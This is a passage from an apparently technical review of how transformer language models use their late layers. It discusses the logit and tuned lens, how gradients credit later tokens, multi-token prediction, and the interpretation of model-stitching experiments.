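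Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens consistently favoured certain tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. As a result, its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. For comparison, Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the most recent input token.

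Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer *l* an affine map of its own before the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\text{LN}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$, with the model frozen, so that the lens's output matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Like an affine stitch, the map can undo a change of coordinates but cannot replace the layers it skips. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output were largely those that most changed the model's (a rank correlation of 0.89).

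When read with the tuned lens, predictions tend to move smoothly toward the final answer from layer to layer. So part of the sudden progress the logit lens shows after the midpoint comes from a change of coordinates. A stitch could correct for that change, so the curves Lad and colleagues use to locate prediction ensembling would make middle-layer vectors look harder to stitch than they are.

### Early guesses and late revisions

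*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to track the top-ranked next token across the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found provisional guesses from the first layer on. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 60–80% of the early guesses.

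A lens that learned nothing from a layer might also predict "the", because that is the safest guess in English text. Gupta and colleagues partly answer this objection by training another lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. It was still the second most frequent guess in early layers. But their own explanation is close to the objection, since they argue that a layer with hardly any context can do no better than follow overall token frequencies. Such a guess is a prediction only in a weak sense.

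The depth at which different tokens reach first place is more informative. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token the model ends up predicting | First ranked top at layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | 0.16 |
| Third token of a three-token fact | about 12 | 0.38 |
| Fact that is a single token | about 15 | 0.47 |
| Second token of a three-token fact | about 20 | 0.63 |
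| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 | 0.63 |
| First token of a three-token fact | about 27 | 0.84 |

If the lens guesses common words everywhere, determiners will come top in early layers almost automatically, so factual answers are better evidence. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York", the token " City" is easy to predict but not especially common, and tokens like it come top before the middle of the model. The first token of such an answer doesn't come top until about 84% of the depth, close to where Lad and colleagues found the most prediction neurons. So the late layers matter most for hard tokens, and next-token prediction is well under way in the first half of the model when the context makes the answer obvious.

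Late revisions do not always make the model's answer more accurate. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. Answers read from an earlier layer were better than chance, but those from the last layer were not. When most of a text's examples are mislabelled, another wrong label is a plausible continuation, and the late layers seem to have shifted the prediction towards it and away from the correct answer.

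### A switch or a gradient

Averaged over many tokens, the change looks gradual until close to the end. The tuned lens improves from layer to layer, Word-in-Context accuracy rises and falls slowly, and prediction neurons build up over a third of the model. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between their stages fuzzy and say that one layer may take part in several.

CKA results seem to support a sudden switch in the layers' task. A comparison of the vectors at the last token of texts from the Pile grouped a model's layers into blocks, as did Baek and colleagues' comparison of models from the same family. But a few unusually large coordinates can also produce a sharp boundary. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found two that appear at layer 4 and dominate the overall pattern of variation. Once they removed these, the pattern changed smoothly with depth. Such coordinates can dominate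 CKA too, so a block boundary may mark the layer where they appear rather than a change in the layers' task.

An average can also hide sudden changes. If " City" settles at layer 12 and " New" at layer 27, each could switch abruptly while the mean changes gradually. Gupta and colleagues found something like a switch when they looked at a single kind of task. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions, with answers A to D, and film reviews to label "positive" or "negative". They then took the vector at the answer position from a review and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an exam question. When they did this in early layers, the model still output a letter, but beyond a certain depth it output "positive" or "negative". This suggests that the vector has fixed the options by that depth, whereas earlier on the remaining layers can still use the prompt to determine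 the kind of answer. The result doesn't depend on any lens, although the depth of the switch matched the tuned lens's estimate in only three of the four models.

The last layer is the best candidate for a sharp break that holds for all tokens. Belrose and colleagues often saw the pattern of variation drift slowly through the earlier layers, then change sharply at the last one. Busigin and Pinter measured one layer before the end for the same reason. The suppression neurons are also concentrated near the end of the network. A gradual shift towards the next token through the second half of the network, followed by a quick rearrangement in the last layer or two, fits the measurements better than a single switch from concepts to prediction.

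### What the stages predict for a stitch

None of these experiments stitches two models together, so they bear on the late drop only indirectly. A stitch from layer 12 of one 24-layer model to layer 21 of another takes a vector from around the point where features begin to turn into candidates. It skips the layers with the most prediction neurons and inserts the vector where suppression neurons are taking over. Those neurons prune candidates, which in this case no layer has properly built up. Given these stages, the loss should be higher for later targets, as Baek and colleagues observed. It should also rise most steeply as the target moves past the layers that turn features into candidates, and rise much more on hard tokens such as " New" than on easy ones such as " City".

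The tuned lens limits how badly a stitch into a late layer should perform. Belrose and colleagues point out that the lens is in effect a stitch from a middle layer straight to the unembedding of the same model. On the grid in the background section, it lies beyond the right-hand end of the middle row, where no layers remain to run. Its extra loss over the intact model measures the part of the prediction that the skipped layers can supply but an affine map cannot. Since the lens already gives reasonable predictions from the middle of the model, a stitch into a late layer should be able to do so too. It could write a complete prediction into the residual stream in a form that the remaining layers mostly don't change.

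If so, the stitching loss for late targets should level off near the tuned lens's loss at the source layer, at least for models that share a vocabulary. A loss far above that level would suggest that the stitch was poorly trained or that the last layers damage a vector they did not help produce. In either case, the loss would not measure how much late layers differ from middle ones.

We can predict much less from the four stages about late *source* layers, because two models that share these stages could still stitch well from late layer to late layer. Whether they do depends on how similarly they encode their candidate tokens, which we can't determine from measurements inside single models.

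## Why the training objective favours the next token in late layers

The four stages describe what late layers do, but not why training produces this behaviour. Part of the reason may be how training assigns credit. A vector in a middle layer can help predict many later tokens, because attention at later positions can read from it, whereas the vector after the last layer can help predict only one.

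### Two parts of the gradient

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual-stream vector at position *t* after layer $\ell$, let $\mathcal{L}_s$ be the loss at position *s*, where the model predicts token *s* + 1, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the sum of these losses. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a vector is the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the loss fastest, and training adjusts the weights that produced the vector so that it moves the other way. For the vector at position *t*, the gradient has two parts:

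$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}}_{\text{next token}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s>t} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

Losses at positions before *t* drop out because a decoder-only model never passes information backwards.

Only attention moves information between positions, so a change to $h_{\ell,t}$ can reach the loss at a later position *s* only if attention in some layer above $\ell$ carries it there. Following the change up by one layer gives

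$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \sum_{r=t}^{s} \left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1,r}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial h_{\ell+1,r}}$$

The change stays at its own position when *r* = *t*, and attention in layer $\ell+1$ carries it to position *r* when *r* > *t*. There is no attention after the last layer, *L*, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ depends only on $h_{L,s}$, so the later-token part is exactly zero there.

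In "The capital of France is Paris", the next-token part of the gradient for the vector at "France" favours information that helps predict " is". The later-token part favours information that attention at " is" can fetch to predict " Paris". The table shows how many routes a 24-layer model has for fetching that information. A route is a path that information can take between positions, and paths that differ in their layers or intermediate positions count separately.

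| Vector at "France" after layer | Attention layers still to come | Routes to the next position | Routes to the position after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 78 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 24, anything the vector at "France" still holds about Paris is useless for the rest of the text. The same is true during generation, because the last vector affects later tokens only through the token the model picks.

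### What the derivation leaves open

The result for the last layer is exact, but it does not show where the shift begins, because the number of remaining attention layers falls by one at every layer. The size of the later-token part depends on how much those remaining layers fetch. It is already close to zero in the middle of the model if attention in layers 13 to 24 fetches almost nothing, but it stays large until just before the end if layer 24 fetches a lot.

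A zero gradient neither rewards keeping information for later tokens nor trains the model to remove it, so any pressure to remove it must come from the next-token part. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly any change to a vector of 1,024 numbers will change some logits, so leftover information can distort the prediction.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives a possible example of late layers discarding information that the next token doesn't depend on. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from simple random processes, then used linear regression to recover the "belief state", the probabilities of the process's hidden states given the sequence so far. In one process, RRXOR, different belief states can imply the same next-token probabilities, and the final layer represented them poorly. The final layer represented them well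 for another process, Mess3, where the researchers expected the distinctions to persist. But no single layer represented the RRXOR belief states well, though all the layers together did, so we can't conclude that the late layers discarded them.

A vector used only to predict the next token can still represent concepts. For example, the GPT-2 vector described earlier both represents drinks and promotes words for them.

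The derivation is also of limited help in explaining the stitching result. In a stitch from a middle layer to a late one, extra information about later tokens should do little harm, because an affine map can discard it. The derivation gives a better reason to expect trouble in a stitch from a late layer to a middle one, because A may have dropped information that B's attention would draw from earlier positions. Even then, the vector at the current position already contains A's prediction, which the stitch could pass to B.

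### Training without credit for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much the later-token part matters in practice by removing it during training. In their "myopic" models, attention can still learn to fetch information from earlier positions, but the loss at a later position no longer affects how the model computes the earlier vectors.

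Myopic training helps distinguish two explanations for why vectors at earlier positions are useful at later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features at one position specifically for later positions. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. Myopic training prevents pre-caching, so the extra loss of a myopic model measures how much pre-caching matters.

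Wu and colleagues trained versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, with earlier positions' vectors supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 1.93 of that, or about 94%. The third row suggests that preparing for later positions reduces the ordinary model's next-token performance by only 0.02. So in a small model, mostly the same features help predict both the next token and later tokens. If that is right, the later-token part can disappear towards the last layer and is unlikely to change what the layers hold by much as it does.

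This may not hold for larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The gap could also be larger on long texts, because short sequences leave little room for planning ahead.

Transformers can pre-cache when a task requires it. In a synthetic task, each position receives a random number $x_n$. The correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers with probability *p*, and $x_n$ otherwise. A two-layer model does best if it computes $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as it receives $x_n$, although the current output does not use that value. The ordinary models learned to do this even at *p* = 0.01, when about 90% of these values are never needed. Their normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

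The last vector in an ordinary model still contained $\sin(10x_n)$, even though no later position could read it there, so information can remain in the last vector even when training doesn't reward keeping it. But this model outputs a single number, so it can store information in most directions of its 128-number vector without affecting the output. A language model's unembedding leaves much less room to store information this way.

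### The depth at which later tokens are easiest to decode

Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well one vector in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, predicts the next four tokens. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next two tokens are " New" and " York". They took the vector at " in" and inserted it at the same layer at the end of an unrelated prompt. For each layer, they trained a prompt of ten vectors so that the model would continue as it had on the original text.

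Accuracy at predicting the token after next was highest in the middle of the model, exceeding 48% at layer 14. A baseline that guesses each token from the one before it reached 20.1%. Accuracy at predicting the next token was highest at the last layer. We would expect this pattern if middle layers help predict several later tokens and the last layers help predict only the next one.

However, some of this pattern follows from the method. To predict " York", the model processes " New" at a new position, and attention at that position has to read the inserted vector. If the vector is inserted after layer 14, 14 layers remain that can read it, and after layer 28 none remain. Accuracy would therefore fall for vectors inserted near the last layer, whatever they contained. Pal and colleagues measured how well the model's remaining layers can use the vector, so late vectors may hold more information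 about later tokens than the accuracy suggests.

Linear maps avoid this problem because they don't use the remaining layers. But at layer 14, the map that predicts the final-layer vector at a later position was only 17–29% accurate, depending on the kind of token at the starting position. So most of the success at middle layers depends on further processing by the model. The test also covered only 1,000 positions, and GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly at all of them.

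### When later positions stop needing the upper layers

The later-token part of the gradient depends on what attention in the upper layers reads from earlier positions. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the vectors at all earlier positions from a chosen layer *k* onwards in 32-layer models and left the current position alone. In one version they froze the earlier vectors, so all higher layers received their layer-*k* values. In another they replaced the vectors at layer *k* with random ones of the same length.

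| Task and model | Freezing does little harm from | Random vectors do little harm from |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | about layer 16 | about layers 20–25 |
| Simple arithmetic: Llemma-7B | layer 16 | the top 10% of layers |
| Questions about a paragraph: Llama2-7B | about layer 20 | about layers 25–27 |
| Questions about a paragraph: Yi-6B | layer 25 | never fully |
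| Questions about a paragraph: Mistral-7B | layer 30 | never fully |

Freezing is the more relevant test here. If freezing earlier positions from layer 16 does no harm, the answer doesn't depend on anything the upper half computes at those positions. Attention in the upper half can still matter. In arithmetic, substituting random vectors did harm until close to the last layer, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. The model evidently still retrieves the numbers in those layers, but their layer-16 representations are good enough.

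Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the vector for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the vector was replaced early enough and "Rome" if it was replaced in the top third of the layers. By then, the current position already held the information needed for the answer.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model only at earlier positions hardly affected later ones. When they included the effect on the current position's prediction, the second-half layers were about as important as the others.

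However, a few layers at the top of Llama did affect later positions, although they have the fewest attention layers above them. The division was also weaker in the Qwen 3 models, and Qwen3-32B only began to combine information across positions at around layer 40 of 64. The later-token part therefore seems to become small somewhere in the second half of many models, at a depth that depends on the model and the task. These experiments intervene on a few kinds of problem and don't measure gradients on ordinary training text, so they can only approximate the size of the later-token part.

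A similar fading occurs in models that never predict a next token. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the layer-skipping test to protein models, including ESM2, which fills in masked amino acids using the sequence on both sides. In the largest ESM2, with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on later layers. The derivation accounts for this too, because whenever a model makes a separate prediction at each position, the last vector at a position serves only that prediction. Late layers may therefore specialise because the model has an output at every position, whether or not that output is the next token.

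### Changing the objective

A better test of the derivation is to change the loss and see whether the layers change. Csordás and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems, training models of 244 million parameters either on the whole text or only on the answers. When the loss covers only the answers, the next-token part of the gradient is zero at most question positions. Only the later-token part remains, so even fairly late layers at those positions should help predict the answer.

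The researchers then replaced vectors with uninformative averages, one position and layer at a time, to see how far through the layers the model kept using each token. Models trained only on the answers used more of their layers. On one set of longer problems, the standard transformer's accuracy was 48% with this training and 41% when the loss also covered the questions. The researchers suggest that training only on answers saves capacity because the model doesn't have to predict unpredictable questions, which would explain the higher accuracy as well as the use of more layers would. They judged the use of layers by eye, from four examples. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model only on answers did not have the same effect.

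Multi-token prediction changes the objective in a way that is more relevant to late layers. The model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$ is the loss on the token *k* places after the next one, and λ sets the weight of the *K* extra losses. In the design that *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) describes, the last layer is replaced by several parallel ones, called heads, one for each token to predict.

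Suppose a 24-layer model has four heads on top of 23 shared layers, and each head predicts a different one of the next four tokens. The vector after layer 23 receives gradients from four losses at its own position. In an ordinary model, that vector could help predict later tokens only through layer 24's attention. If the next-token objective narrows the late layers, layers 20 to 23 should hold more information about the second, third and fourth tokens ahead than they do in an ordinary model. Those tokens should also be easiest to decode at a deeper layer, and most of the narrowing should happen inside the heads. But the late shared layers might still turn features into candidate tokens, because the model is still trained to predict tokens.

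No published layer-by-layer comparison seems to test this. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained with the two losses, but it pooled all the layers below the output. On a task that requires planning, both kinds of model held a lot of information about future tokens. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also reports that ordinary models contain a lot of this information, which some extra training can bring out. So next-token training does not prevent a model from preparing for later tokens, though neither result shows how much of that preparation survives in late layers.

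*On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) added heads to models already trained to predict the next token. Training the rest of the model together with the heads gave better predictions of the second token than freezing it. Perhaps the original top layers held too little information about that token, but training more weights would probably have helped anyway.

There are also signs that predicting the next token competes with predicting later ones. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens*, multi-token prediction harms smaller models and starts to help only above one to three billion parameters. If both goals always favoured the same features, the extra losses should do no harm. This pattern fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that pre-caching increases with model size, since larger models have more capacity to spare.

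The closest layer-by-layer evidence comes from a different change to the loss. In *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026) compared two models by training linear maps for every layer to predict the tokens one, two and three places ahead, using the model's own frozen unembedding. The models were the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and LayerSkip, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict the next token from early layers as well.

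At every layer before the last, LayerSkip's vectors predicted the next token better than the ordinary model's, by up to 22 percentage points. They also better predicted the tokens two and three positions ahead, by a smaller margin, except on one set of programming problems, where the models were about equal three tokens ahead. Some of the improvement on later tokens could be because knowing " New" makes " York" easier to guess, and some could come from LayerSkip's additional training. But the stronger next-token objective did not reduce the information in these layers about the near future, which counts against a simple trade-off between predicting the next token and keeping information about later ones.

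Researchers could test whether the next-token objective contributes to the late drop by training pairs of models with one head and pairs with four, then stitching each pair from the middle to the same late layers. A much smaller drop with four heads would be evidence that the objective contributes. A drop of about the same size would suggest that the cause is the computation the stitch skips.

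## Skipped layers and the training of the stitch

A stitch from a middle layer to a late one skips every layer in between, and an affine map cannot replicate their computation. That alone could make the stitching loss rise as the target moves later, whatever the late layers do. The way the stitch is trained also affects how much we can infer about the two models from a high or low loss.

### Counting the layers that run

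If the source is layer *k* of A, and the target is layer *t* of B's *m* layers, the stitched model runs

$$k + (m - t + 1)$$

layers. With two 24-layer models, a stitch from layer 12 to layer 21 runs twelve layers of A and the last four of B, which makes 16. The stitch has to stand in for layers 13 to 20. The Pythia pair that Baek and colleagues describe runs 16 layers of one 24-layer model and 22 of the other, which makes 38, and it still works.

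The second stitch, the Pythia one, joins layers that are further apart in depth than the first, so it should perform worse if distance alone caused the damage. Baek and colleagues report no loss for it, but its success suggests that running layers twice does less harm than skipping them.

In an intact model, the vector that enters layer 21 is

$$h_{20} = h_{12} + \sum_{\ell=13}^{20}\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}\right)$$

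An affine stitch can supply only the part of this sum that is an affine function of $h_{12}$ at the same position. It loses whatever attention brings in from other positions, unless $h_{12}$ already predicts it. It also loses anything that depends on a combination of features. Suppose an MLP neuron in layer 15 promotes " Paris" only when the vector contains both "capital city" and "France". An affine map can promote " Paris" whenever "France" is present, but then it promotes " Paris" just as much after "The president of France is".

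### How much a linear map can replace

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) tested linear maps between layers of a single model, so differences between models played no part. They recorded the vector after every layer at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. For every pair of layers, they used linear regression to fit a matrix that maps the earlier vector to the later one. These maps are self-stitches trained by direct matching, without the constant vector *b*.

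In the 48-layer GPT-2, they used the maps to jump from each layer straight to the last one and then applied the unembedding. From early layers, the jump produced the same top token as the intact model at 28–45% of positions, and its top token was among the intact model's ten most likely at 62–82%. The logit lens, which leaves the vector unchanged, agreed with the model less often than the fitted maps did, by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44.

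A matrix can recover much of the prediction even over a very long jump, but near-full agreement with the intact model requires nearly all the layers. Yom Din and colleagues tested this with early exit, in which the model stops at a token as soon as the prediction from the jump looks confident enough. A 24-layer GPT-2 could skip only 3.3 layers on average while agreeing with the intact model 95% of the time. That average includes easy tokens, for which the model could stop much sooner.

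They repeated the jumps to the last layer in GPT-2 models with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The results largely overlapped when plotted against relative depth. A jump from halfway skips 6 layers in the smallest model and 24 in the largest, but the predictions get worse by about the same amount. The share of the model that a stitch skips therefore seems to matter more than the number of layers, at least in GPT-2. The results for the two sizes of BERT did not overlap in this way.

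The position of the missing layers also matters. Some versions of the 24-layer GPT-2 alternated between real layers and linear maps, which spread the gaps through the model. Some of these predicted better than a version with the same number of real layers and one long jump at the end. A stitch from the middle to a late layer also skips all the missing layers in one jump.

Yom Din and colleagues replaced only the attention, only the MLPs or only the normalisation with linear maps to find out which part of a layer is hardest to replace. Replacing attention did the least harm, although the linear map works on each position separately and so cannot bring in information from the context. They suggest that the early layers have often already gathered the necessary context.

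If that is right, a stitch into a late layer loses more from the missing MLPs than from the missing attention. However, single sentences contain little context for attention to retrieve. Late attention may matter more in the longer documents on which Baek and colleagues tested their stitches, and it was essential in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's arithmetic experiment.

None of this shows a special break near the end of GPT-2. In BERT, the pairs of layers that a matrix connects well form two clusters, which seem to correspond roughly to the first and second halves of the model. A jump across the middle would then work less well than an equally long jump within one half. BERT learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so a division into two halves is not unique to models that predict the next token.

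### Subtracting a self-stitch

For a stitch between two models, one can estimate the cost of the skipped layers by stitching B to itself over the same relative depths. Subtracting that loss gives

$$D(k,t) = \mathcal{L}(A_k \to B_t) - \mathcal{L}(B_{k'} \to B_t)$$

where $k'$ is the layer of B at the same relative depth as layer *k* of A. Both stitches leave out the same layers of B, so *D* is roughly the cost of using A's vector in place of B's own. The comparison is fair only if both stitches have the same training and the same test text.

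The losses in this table are invented. Both models have 24 layers, the source is always layer 12, and the intact model B has a loss of 2.50.

| Target layer in B | Layers skipped | Loss, A into B | Loss, B into B | Difference *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 0.15 |
| 17 | 4 | 2.78 | 2.62 | 0.16 |
| 21 | 8 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 0.17 |

The third column rises by 0.35 and the self-stitch rises by 0.33, so almost the same late drop in performance occurs without a second model. If the self-stitch into layer 21 had a loss of 2.60, *D* would grow from 0.15 to 0.40. That would suggest that A's middle vectors lack something that B's last layers get from B's own middle vectors, or encode it in a form that an affine map cannot convert.

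The subtraction is harder to interpret because the models differ in width. A self-stitch in Pythia-1.4B has twice as many matrix entries as a stitch from Pythia-410M. The vectors from Pythia-410M can also vary in at most half of the larger model's dimensions. Some of *D* could come from that restriction, so its growth from one target to the next is more informative than its size.

Subtracting a self-stitch still does not show whether late layers do a different kind of work. If B's late layers switch to predicting the next token, the switch also harms a stitch from B's middle to B's end, so the subtraction removes its effect. Comparing self-stitches that skip the same number of layers at different depths could reveal a switch. Stitches from layer 4 to layer 13 and from layer 12 to layer 21 both skip eight layers, and a late change of function should make the second perform worse than the first.

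Even this comparison has a confound, because twelve layers run after the first stitch and only four after the second. Those later layers might repair a faulty vector or make it worse. In a 24-layer model, moving a gap of the same size always changes how many layers follow it.

### Stitching from a late layer to an earlier one

A stitch in the other direction is a better test of whether late layers have lost information. If we stitch layer 20 of A to layer 13 of B, the model runs 20 + 12 = 32 layers and skips none, so missing layers could not explain a high loss. A high loss would mean that A's late vectors no longer contain something B uses, that the stitch cannot convert that information, or that training failed to find a good map.

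*Model Stitching* found that small image classifiers tolerated stitches from late layers to much earlier ones but lost accuracy when the source layer was at a shallower relative depth than the target. This pattern appeared across 16 ResNets, a common type of image network, and skipped layers would produce it.

In a ResNet, though, later layers also represent the image at a lower resolution. A stitch to a later layer usually has to shrink the image and lose detail, while a stitch to an earlier layer only has to copy values into a larger grid. The researchers mention this as a possible reason for the difference. Transformer layers all have the same number of positions, so this problem would not arise in language models.

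A *low* loss from late to middle would not prove that the information has survived. The researchers consider two reasons a stitch from late to early could succeed in their classifiers. The late layers may preserve the details of the image, or they may preserve only the class, which the stitch passes on. In a language model, A's next-token prediction corresponds to the class.

One could keep the stitch from passing on A's next-token prediction by using A's late vectors only at earlier positions and leaving B's own vector at the current one. B's prediction would then depend on what its attention can retrieve from A's late vectors. The predictions in those vectors are for tokens already in the text, so they would help B little. A high loss in this test would be much better evidence that late layers drop information than anything in the published grid.

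### Stitches that do the missing work

If an affine stitch fails only because it cannot compute enough, a more powerful stitch should succeed. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) tested this in image classifiers by joining very low layers to very high ones with nonlinear stitches. One combined network fed the lower layers of a ResNet-50 into the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, and came close to the accuracy of the two originals on ImageNet.

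That result is useful for building networks out of parts, but it is weak evidence that the joined layers are similar. A sufficiently powerful stitch could even connect the raw pixels to the last layer by learning to perform the computation of all the layers in between.

Comparing a weak stitch with a strong one is more informative. Researchers could train an affine stitch and a small MLP stitch at every point on the language-model grid. If the MLP removed most of the late drop, the cause would be nonlinear processing that the affine stitch could not perform. An MLP that works on one position at a time could not replace skipped attention, so any remaining drop would include the effect of missing context. Repeating the test with untrained source networks, which Bansal and colleagues used as a control for simple stitches, would show how much the MLP achieves without useful features.

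### What a low stitching loss measures

Even an affine stitch can succeed in ways that have little to do with similarity. Under task-loss training, any vector that leads B to the right token counts as a success, including one that B would never produce itself. Direct matching instead fits the stitch to B's own vectors:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum \left\lVert W h_k^A + b - h_{t-1}^B \right\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over many token positions, and $h_{t-1}^B$ is the vector that normally enters target layer *t*.

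Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti), all trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They first checked whether each method rates a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. They then checked whether it matches a layer with the corresponding layer of a network trained from a different random start. The table gives the share of layers that each method matched correctly.

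| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance between vectors | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

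The first column is the strongest evidence against task-loss training, because recognising a layer as most similar to itself should be easy. The stitches started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test, so the later training must have caused the failures. Random guessing among the transformer's twelve layers would score 8.3% in the last column, and only CKA and the distance between vectors score much higher.

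Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss training produces vectors unlike any the second network normally processes. For each layer, they trained a separate network to detect such vectors. These detectors could usually tell the output of a task-loss stitch from the layer's normal vectors, often perfectly, even though most of the stitched networks classified images very well. Where direct matching gave high accuracy, its vectors looked normal to the detectors.

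This weakens the claim that middle layers stitch "reasonably well" more than it weakens the evidence for the late drop. In their view, task-loss training can still show that two layers don't fit together. If a stitch fails even though it can use any vector that works, the mismatch is probably real. The late drop is a partial failure of this kind, but its size also depends on the loss at earlier target layers, which unusual vectors may have made misleadingly low.

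*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the following layers ignore. In Pythia-12B, for example, a squared error would depend heavily on the two dominant coordinates that Belrose and colleagues found, whether or not they affected the prediction. As a compromise, the paper proposes matching B's internal vectors at every layer from the stitch to the one before the output.

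Switching to direct matching would probably not remove the late drop. Balogh and Jelasity found very low similarity between late layers of the same network in transformers trained on ImageNet. They suggest that the task was too hard for these small networks, which left the late vectors brittle or confined them to a few dimensions. These networks do not predict the next token, so something other than next-token prediction can make late layers hard to match.

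### When unrelated networks fit together

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that represent entirely different information. One network had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits, and the other had learned to name the colour of plain patches with no digits. They joined the first layers of the colour network to the last layers of the digit network and trained the stitch on coloured patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99% for the intact digit network on its own task.

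They then did without the first network. For each class, they drew one random vector and produced thousands of copies with a little noise added. A stitch could connect these clusters to the digit network without loss. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same method gave under 5% accuracy at the two earliest positions, 97% at the third and 100% at all later ones.

Smith and colleagues think that such stitches succeed because the vectors form well-separated clusters. When they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap, accuracy fell. The meaning of the clusters hardly matters. They stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch to shift every answer by one, so that an image of a 7 was classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

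In classifiers, a late stitch can work even if the two models arrange their classes differently, because few layers remain and a simple map can assign each cluster to an answer. This is much harder in language models. An affine map on vectors of *d* numbers can freely place at most *d* + 1 points in general position, which is more than enough for ten classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the stitch can freely place only a small fraction of the clusters, so it depends much more on the two models arranging their tokens in similar ways.

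A failed stitch is also ambiguous because, as Smith and colleagues point out, either no good linear map exists or training didn't find it. They trained all their ImageNet stitches for 20 rounds with a single learning rate, and suspect that some of the early ones might have worked with longer training. Failures in the language-model grid may also be due to training.

### The stitches that are hardest to train

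If poor training caused the late drop, late stitches would have to be harder to train than earlier ones. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that late stitches were easier to train than earlier ones in large vision models. They stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images with text, and used the result to classify satellite images. Both models have 24 layers, and the stitch always connected the same depth in both. It was a two-layer MLP, so it could compute more than an affine map.

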